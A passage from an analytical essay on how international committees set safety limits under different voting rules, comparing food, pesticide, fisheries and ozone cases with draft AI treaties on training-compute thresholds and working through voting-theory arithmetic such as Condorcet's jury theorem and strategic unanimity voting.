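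The Scher draft's list of possible checks includes chips that the council could switch off remotely if it cannot verify compliance. With a veto, the United States and China would each have some protection against a decision to switch off its own chips. If a 15-member council could make that decision by simple majority, eight members could outvote both countries, and neither would be likely to sign. The technology is also not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip controls that could withstand tampering by a capable state.

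The book's treaty therefore makes decisions easier to reach but is less likely to bind the states that matter most. A double majority, as in the ozone treaty, would only partly solve this problem. If there were only two leading AI states and they formed one of the two groups, a majority of that group would require both to agree, so each would again have a veto.

A third proposal, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), relies less on a fixed ban. It recommends a "conditional" treaty that would require strict oversight of development above a compute threshold. Auditors would examine the model and the company's information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

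This makes the exact threshold less important, because a run above it can go ahead if it passes the audits. But the institutes could still disagree, as in the example. One might believe the team that saw a dangerous hacker, and another the team that saw a leaked test. States would then need a rule for deciding when the network had found a risk unacceptable, and they would probably argue about it much as they would about a veto over the threshold.

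### How AI differs from meat and refrigerants

Few states can build the most advanced models. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the limit elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. If a hundred other states adopted a limit without these two, it would achieve little. But in Codex, a hundred importing countries can matter a great deal because exporters want to sell to them.

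The supply of chips is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, so the treaty needs Taiwan's cooperation, but Beijing is unlikely to accept Taiwan as an ordinary member. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the practice under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Taiwan has not joined that treaty, but it allows inspections and says it complies.

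Much of the evidence is secret. Pesticide companies also keep studies confidential, but with advanced AI, governments have their own military reasons for secrecy. Under the book's treaty, the agency may not share information about a declared training run unless it finds a breach. In the example there was no breach, so council members might have to judge the director-general's decision from whatever the director-general chose to tell them. In the Scher draft, the technical body must pass all its information, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Those two countries would be better informed when they vote, but the other parties have no right to the same information.

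Another difference is that AI companies may replace a model within months. Ractopamine was the same molecule in 2012 as in 1993, so JECFA could review it repeatedly until governments were ready to vote. By the time two teams of testers agreed about the model in the example, the company might have withdrawn it, and people might be using a more capable successor.

Finally, some of the harm may be irreversible. Toxicologists can find a limit by giving rats doses that make them ill, but nobody can safely find the limit for superintelligence by exceeding it. Scher and colleagues argue that the limit must apply before anyone trains a dangerous model, because controlling how people use a finished one would require much more intrusive inspections. The ordinary approach of collecting evidence first is still reasonable for some other AI harms, such as fraudulent emails that criminals write with a model's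 help, because governments can measure the damage and respond to it.

### The case against

Scher and colleagues set out many of the objections themselves. Their agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets through inspections, and end the American lead. They accept these drawbacks because they consider a race towards superintelligence more dangerous.

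That judgement rests on weak evidence by the standards of food safety. No experiment supports either 10²⁴ FLOP or the EU's 10²⁵, and the case for the agreement relies heavily on expert opinion. Scher and colleagues say many experts see a chance of around 10% that advanced AI will cause human extinction. They also cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure, and all were guessing about something that has never happened.

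Supporters of the ban reply that nobody can predict at what scale dangerous capabilities will appear, so a limit that waits for proof might come too late. The UN panel's warning supports this. This is a good reason to act before the evidence is complete, but it doesn't show that the right action is a ban, or that the ban should start at 10²⁴ instead of 10²⁵. Accepting those conclusions requires believing that the danger is large, that it might arrive without much warning, and that lighter measures such as audits would miss it. People who reject any of these claims will find the ban too restrictive.

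The ban would also make it harder to learn whether it was too strict. Inspectors would have no new models above the limit to study, just as the tuna scientists had no data from squares where nobody fished. They could learn a little from the 50 to 100 older models above the limit, but not what that much compute would produce with newer algorithms.

The next objection is that the treaty would entrench the current leaders in AI. Under the Scher draft, the United States and China would run the council, provide the inspectors and receive all the information. Other countries could join the council only if both agreed. Companies that had already trained models above the limit could keep running them, but newcomers could not train equivalent ones. Guterres told the Barbados summit that a small group of powerful actors must not monopolise the governance of AI, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief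 Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*. He also noted that many countries lack the expertise to assess AI systems. Under the draft, those countries would depend on the judgement of the United States and China, even if they wanted to check what those two states were doing.

Scher and colleagues answer that the council reflects the current distribution of power, that it can grow, and that members would have supervised access to chips and AI services. This fairly describes what the two powers might accept, but it is less convincing as a defence of the arrangement, since the two states that can admit others gain from keeping them out. The book's treaty is better on this point because its ten elected members together have a majority.

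Critics can also object to the surveillance, because governments would track chips, interview researchers and watch where some of them work. An authoritarian government could easily abuse these powers. Supporters can reply that superintelligence would be worse, because a handful of people might control it with very little public oversight. That may be true, but it compares the agreement with the worst alternative. Scher and colleagues also mention safeguards, including narrow legal powers and more transparency. A serious treaty would have to spell these out.

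Their proposal may also be out of date already. They believed it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in late 2025, but warned that delay could make it less effective. At the rate of progress they cite, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP one year after they wrote would match a model trained with three times as much at the time of writing. By November 2026, Bessent was speaking of "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. If existing models can already do serious damage, a limit on new training does not address them.

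The most practical objection is that neither government wants such a treaty. The United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against Chinese models (AsiaOne). Scher and colleagues agree that the political will is missing. They propose starting with measures that build confidence and make each side's activities more visible, then adding binding limits. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September looks like such a measure, though neither government has presented it as a step towards limits.

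## What the cases have in common and where they differ

These decisions took between 67 days and eight years, and the number of votes needed explains little of the difference.

| Case | Votes needed | Default outcome | Who decides after deadlock | Time from proposal to decision | Are losers bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth drugs | Simple majority of votes cast | No limit | Nobody, until members vote | 4 years (ractopamine, 2008–2012) | Not at home, but the limit counts against them at the WTO |
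| Glyphosate | 55% of states with 65% of population | Approval runs out | European Commission | Under a year (2023) | Yes, though each state decides on products |
| GM crops | As for glyphosate | On paper no authorisation, in practice authorisation | European Commission | 67 to 135 days after the first vote (2024) | Yes for food and feed, no for cultivation |
| Pesticides and bees | As for glyphosate | The scheme of 2002 | Ministers, on the percentage only | 8 years (2013–2021) | Yes, once the guidance applies |
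| Radioactive food | 54 of 76 weighted votes | Limits lapse (until the rules of 1987) | The same ministers, later | 6 months (1987) | Yes |
| Southern bluefin tuna | All members present | No agreed limit | Nobody, apart from a court's temporary order | 8 years (1995–2003) | Nobody can lose a vote |
| Ozone (methyl bromide) | For an adjustment, two-thirds and a majority in both groups | The existing schedule | The same parties, later | 4 months (exemptions, 2003–2004) | Yes, unless they leave the treaty |
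| EU computing threshold | None in favour; 20 of 27 states or 361 of 720 MEPs can block | The old number, unless the Commission acts | European Commission | No decision 21 months after France's request | Yes |
| Draft AI treaties | Majority of a council, or both the US and China | The looser limit returns after 30 days | Nobody | Untested | Yes, except that the US and China have vetoes in one draft |

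Some of the times are counted from a proposal and others from a request or a first vote, so only large differences mean much. Codex needed the fewest votes but took four years to decide on ractopamine. In most of the quicker cases, the default was something that somebody could not accept for long, such as an approval running out or a ban taking effect. In the slow cases, at least some of the governments that opposed a change were content with the default. Deadlines therefore seem to have sped up decisions more than easy voting rules did.

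### A high bar protects the default

Suppose that fifteen states vote on a proposed limit. Each judges it correctly with a probability of 0.7, independently of the others, so it votes for a sound proposal with probability 0.7 and for an unsound one with probability 0.3. The chance that exactly *k* states vote for a sound proposal is

(ways to choose *k* states out of 15) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(15 − *k*).

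The probability that the proposal passes is the sum of these chances from the required number of votes up to 15. The last column is based on the assumption that half of all proposals are sound.

| Votes needed | A sound proposal passes | An unsound proposal passes | Mistakes per 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.004 | 14 |
| 15 | Under 0.005 | Almost zero | 50 |

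Unanimity prevents unsound decisions by preventing nearly all decisions. Whether this is cautious depends on what happens when a proposal fails.

When ten votes are required, the states fail to adopt a necessary stricter limit 28% of the time, and they permit the sale of a harmful new product 0.4% of the time. The dangerous mistake is about 76 times as likely when they vote on restricting something as when they vote on permitting it, although their judgement and voting rule are the same.

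The default that matters here is what happens in practice when states fail to agree. EU pesticide law requires a large majority to approve a substance, but if the states deadlock twice, the Commission may approve it anyway, so the requirement gives much less protection than it appears to in the table. Having no Codex limit for ractopamine suited the countries that banned the drug, so they defended that default even though it sounds lax.

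The number of votes required should depend on how much worse it is to adopt an unsound proposal than to reject a sound one. In this example, each yes vote beyond the number of no votes multiplies the odds that the proposal is sound by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 7/3. A vote of 9 to 6 therefore puts the odds at (7/3)³, or about 13 to 1. A ten-vote rule still rejects the proposal, which makes sense only if adopting an unsound proposal is at least 13 times as bad as rejecting a sound one. A unanimity rule rejects a proposal even when the vote is 14 to 1, so adopting an unsound proposal would have to be (7/3)¹³, or about 61,000, times as bad.

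Someone who fears that AI will cause human extinction might accept even that ratio. But then unanimity should be required to permit training a model, not to impose restrictions. The Scher draft requires it for both, so it is cautious about individual training runs but not about emergency limits.

### Condorcet's theorem and shared evidence

In the example, a simple majority is right 95% of the time although each state is right only 70% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet explained this in 1785 with his jury theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out. If the members of a group judge independently, and each is right with the same probability above one half, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches certainty. When each state is right 70% of the time, a majority vote among three states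 is right 78% of the time. But if each state is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote among fifteen states is right 21% of the time.

The theorem also assumes that the question has a right answer. Whether a drug damages the liver is such a question, but philosophers disagree about whether questions like whether society should accept a 10% loss of bees have correct answers. Voters may also be less reliable when they have to choose an exact number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a climate panel that can easily tell that temperatures will rise, but not that they will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees. A government may likewise be good at judging that a residue limit should be low but poor at judging whether it should be 10 or 15 micrograms.

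One way to avoid this is for each state to name a number and for the committee to take the middle one. If five states name 5, 5, 10, 20 and 50 micrograms, the middle answer is 10 and the average is 18. If the last state exaggerates and names 500, the average rises to 108 but the middle answer stays at 10. The method works well only if the states' errors fall on both sides of the truth. Among the three tuna countries, Japan wanted the highest catch, so the middle answer would always have come from Australia or New Zealand.

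Independence is the least realistic assumption. A secret ballot stops states from copying each other's votes, but they have usually read the same risk assessment, and if it is misleading, it misleads many of them at once. Suppose that the assessment is good five times out of six, and each state is then right 80% of the time. The sixth time it is misleading, and each state is right only 20% of the time. On average each state is still right 70% of the time, as before:

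| Votes needed | Sound proposal passes: independent | Sound proposal passes: shared evidence | Unsound proposal passes: independent | Unsound proposal passes: shared evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95% | 83% | 5% | 17% |
| 10 | 72% | 78% | 0.4% | 16% |
| 15 | 0.5% | 3% | Almost 0 | 0.6% |

A majority now makes more than three times as many mistakes. The ten-vote rule has also lost most of its value as a safeguard, because unsound proposals pass almost as often as under a simple majority. Adding states hardly helps, because a simple majority can't be right more often than the assessments are good, about 83% of the time. A second assessment based on different studies would help more than requiring more votes. This is a reason to take the disagreement between IARC and the EU agencies about glyphosate seriously, even though IARC was outnumbered.

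Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, give a formula for this ceiling. If each member is right with probability *p* and the members' underlying judgements have correlation *ρ*, even an infinitely large majority is wrong with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) ÷ √*ρ*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For *p* = 0.7 and *ρ* = 0.5 this is 23%, compared with 30% for a single member. They tested a fuller version of the model on 174,384 votes that 28 language models cast when checking facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and the truth of answers. Models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6, and asking the same model three times brought almost no gain. Choosing the number of required votes to suit the costs of the two mistakes reduced losses by about 13%, and allowing for correlation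 as well brought the total to about 16%. States are not language models, and nobody has a comparable record of their votes with known right answers. But the mathematics applies to any voters that share sources of error.

If the fifteen states form three blocs of five, and the members of each bloc always vote together, only three judgements remain. Requiring eight votes is then the same as requiring ten, because both take two blocs. Under either rule, a sound proposal passes 78% of the time and an unsound one 22% of the time.

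### States that think about when their vote matters

So far the states have voted for what they believe. But *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that members of a group may have reason not to, even if all of them want the right decision. It models a jury that needs a unanimous vote to convict, so a juror's vote changes the verdict only if everyone else votes guilty. A juror who leans towards innocence can therefore reason that, if their vote matters, all the others have seen signs of guilt and are probably right. The juror then votes guilty. If everyone always did this, the votes would carry no information, and jurors could not infer guilt from them. In the model, jurors therefore ignore their own doubts only some of the time.

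All fifteen states can reason the same way. If sound and unsound proposals are equally common, passing an unsound one is as bad as rejecting a sound one, and all fifteen votes are needed, then a state that judges a proposal unsound votes for it about 86% of the time. At that rate, fourteen yes votes from the others exactly balance its own doubts, so it has no reason to prefer either vote.

| Rule and behaviour | Sound proposal passes | Unsound proposal passes |
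|---|---|---|
| 8 votes needed, honest | 95% | 5% |
| 15 votes needed, honest | 0.5% | Almost 0 |
| 15 votes needed, strategic | 52% | 21% |

Strategic voting makes unanimity worse than a simple majority in both respects. With three states instead of fifteen, an unsound proposal would pass 14% of the time, so adding members makes this mistake more likely. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that the same can happen with juries. Under a simple majority, a state in this example has no reason to vote against its own judgement, because its vote matters only if the other fourteen split 7 to 7, and an even split gives no evidence for either side.

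The result depends on the assumptions that members have private information, share a goal, do not talk before they vote and must reach a verdict. Coughlan (2014, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*) allowed for mistrials and limited discussion. He found conditions under which jurors vote honestly and unanimity does better than any other rule. Committees of states are closer to his version, because they talk for years and a failed vote usually leads to another meeting. But Feddersen, quoted in *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002), said that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought".

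Experiments support part of the theory. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) describes groups of three or six people who faced a similar choice. Under a unanimity rule, many of them voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence. But the groups' decisions fitted the model less well than the individual votes did. People may also want to vote for what they think is true, and even a weak desire to do so can outweigh strategy in a large group, because one vote rarely decides the outcome.

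None of the cases clearly shows governments suppressing their doubts in this way. The tuna commission is the only one with a history of unanimous voting, and Japan did not conclude from its two partners' votes that they were probably right. It already knew their data and wanted to catch more fish. Governments do vote strategically, but mostly because they want different results. The table's row for honest voting under unanimity, in which almost nothing passes, is therefore a better guide to the tuna commission than the row for strategic voting.

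### Three states and two questions

A vote can also give a puzzling result even when every state is honest and consistent. Suppose three states must decide whether to tighten a limit. They agree that they should do so only if a suspected effect is real and its harm would be unacceptable.

| State | Is the effect real? | Would it be unacceptable if real? | Stricter limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
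| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three states think the effect is real, and two think it would be unacceptable, but two also reject the stricter limit. If the committee votes only on the limit, it keeps the old one. If it votes on each of the two questions and follows the results, it has to tighten the limit, although only state A wants this.

The problem first came up in courts, where judges can vote on the verdict or on the separate points of law behind it. *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin, 2018) reports that legal scholars have found no clear-cut solution, and that the philosopher Philip Pettit extended the problem to groups in general, including political assemblies and expert committees.

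List (2006), in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, compares how well the two methods find the truth. Treat acceptability as a question with a right answer for the moment, and let fifteen states each be right 70% of the time on each question, independently. When the stricter limit is needed, a state gets both answers right only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time:

| Method | A needed limit passes | A limit passes although the effect is not real |
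|---|---|---|
| One vote on the limit | 47% | 0.6% |
| Separate votes on the two questions | 90% | 5% |

With separate votes, these bodies catch far more real dangers but also set more needless limits. This is worthwhile if missing a danger is a much worse mistake than setting a needless limit.

But separate votes work badly when states can tell that something is wrong but not what it is. Suppose all fifteen states on a committee think a chemical is dangerous. Five suspect that it damages the liver, five that it damages the heart, and five that it causes cancer. The committee would reject each of these findings by 10 votes to 5, even though it would vote 15 to 0 that the chemical is dangerous. List gives a similar example of a space agency whose experts each suspect a different part of a shuttle. A committee that votes on findings should therefore vote on the broad question of harm before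 it votes on particular mechanisms.

States also have an incentive to misreport their findings. In the example, B accepts that the effect is real but opposes the stricter limit. If the committee votes on the two questions, B can block the stricter limit by denying the effect. C can do the same by calling the harm acceptable. List explains that if all members care mainly about the outcome, both voting methods lead to the same decision, and the committee's stated findings may be false.

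The obvious remedy is to have different people answer the two questions, as Codex tries to do with expert panels and governments. The zilpaterol debate gives this some support. Members confirmed that the experts' assessment was robust, and 49 of them then voted against the limits. They could be candid about the science because accepting it did not commit them to the limits. If a separate vote on the science had settled the matter, some would probably have criticised the heart and residue studies more. So it makes sense to publish the assessors' finding and each government's reasons, but to hold the final vote on the limit itself. A and its allies will sometimes lose that vote even when they have a majority on both questions, but everyone will be able to see why from the published reasons.

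### Four claims about deadlock

Many proposals for international bodies would send a deadlock to a higher level. The cases suggest that this helps only if the higher body has different members, a different rule or new information. The GM crop case supports this, since the same states voted again under the same rule and stayed deadlocked. The bee case is also consistent with it, because ministers replaced officials and received a narrower question.

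The clearest counter-example is the glyphosate appeal of November 2017, when the same states compromised without new science. The Codex vote of 2012 and the radiation deal of 1987 also came from bodies that had already failed, so the claim is too strong as it stands. A different body is not always enough either. The tribunal in Hamburg had different members and a different rule, and it considered the tuna dispute afresh, but it did not bring the parties to an agreement.

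The 2023 glyphosate vote suggests that abstaining shifts responsibility for a decision to someone else, in that case the Commission. But this can happen only where the rules count abstentions against a proposal and another body can then decide. The seven Codex members that abstained on ractopamine left the choice to the other 136, not to a higher authority. Even within the EU, states may abstain for reasons other than avoiding blame, as three did in 2017 when they held out for a longer glyphosate approval.

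The tuna case also suggests that formulas agreed in advance may reduce disputes. Since 2011 the members have adopted limits that they could not have agreed on in the 1990s. The ozone treaty's schedules and the limits set in advance for radioactive food had a similar effect, since governments did not have to start from nothing each time.

But each arrangement left something to argue about. The tuna countries now argue about shares of the catch, and the ozone parties argued about exemptions. The EU replaced its stored limits for Japanese food in less than three weeks. The failed tuna formula of 2005 is a more serious counter-example, because the members had agreed on it in principle before they learned that fleets had misreported their catches. A formula needs data that the parties cannot easily falsify. No case yet shows members following a formula that required a painful cut.

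Finally, the size of the majority may matter less than the reason for the conflict. People often treat ractopamine as a warning that a narrow vote settles the text of a standard but not the conflict over it. The ractopamine limits passed by two votes, and the losing countries kept their bans. The hormone limits passed by four votes, and a trade case followed. But the losing countries also kept their rules after the zilpaterol limits passed by 88 to 49. A government that objects to growth drugs in principle has no reason to change its mind because it lost by a wider margin.

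A narrow vote sometimes does change the dispute. The 2017 glyphosate majority was also slim, but unlike a Codex vote it bound the states that lost, so it had more practical effect even though the conflict came back later.

### Nine cases, five of them European

The sample limits how much these comparisons can prove. Five of the nine cases come from the EU or its predecessor, and three of those use the same committee procedure with largely the same governments, so the five are closer to repeated observations of one institution than to independent tests. The two AI cases provide no evidence about how governments behave after a vote, because nobody has yet used either procedure to change a limit.

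We also chose these cases because states disagreed. Most committee decisions are uneventful, and a study of routine decisions in the EU's pesticide committee would make its voting rule look excellent. Studying disputes is useful for finding out what can go wrong, but it can't show how often that happens.

Even if the seven cases with a history were a random sample, a claim that held in all of them could still fail in about a third of other cases, at the usual 95% confidence level. None of the four claims above holds in all seven without amendment.

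In the disputes over bees, tuna and ozone, several things changed at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the voting rule or of the body that decided. If states accept majority voting mainly where they expect to lose little, a good record under majority rule is partly due to the problems being easier.

The cases give their weakest evidence on how often a rule produces the right limit, which is the question behind the error arithmetic. Only a few, such as tuna and radioactive food, have later evidence on whether the limit was right. Governments still disagree about the right answer for ractopamine and glyphosate, so nobody can count the mistakes.
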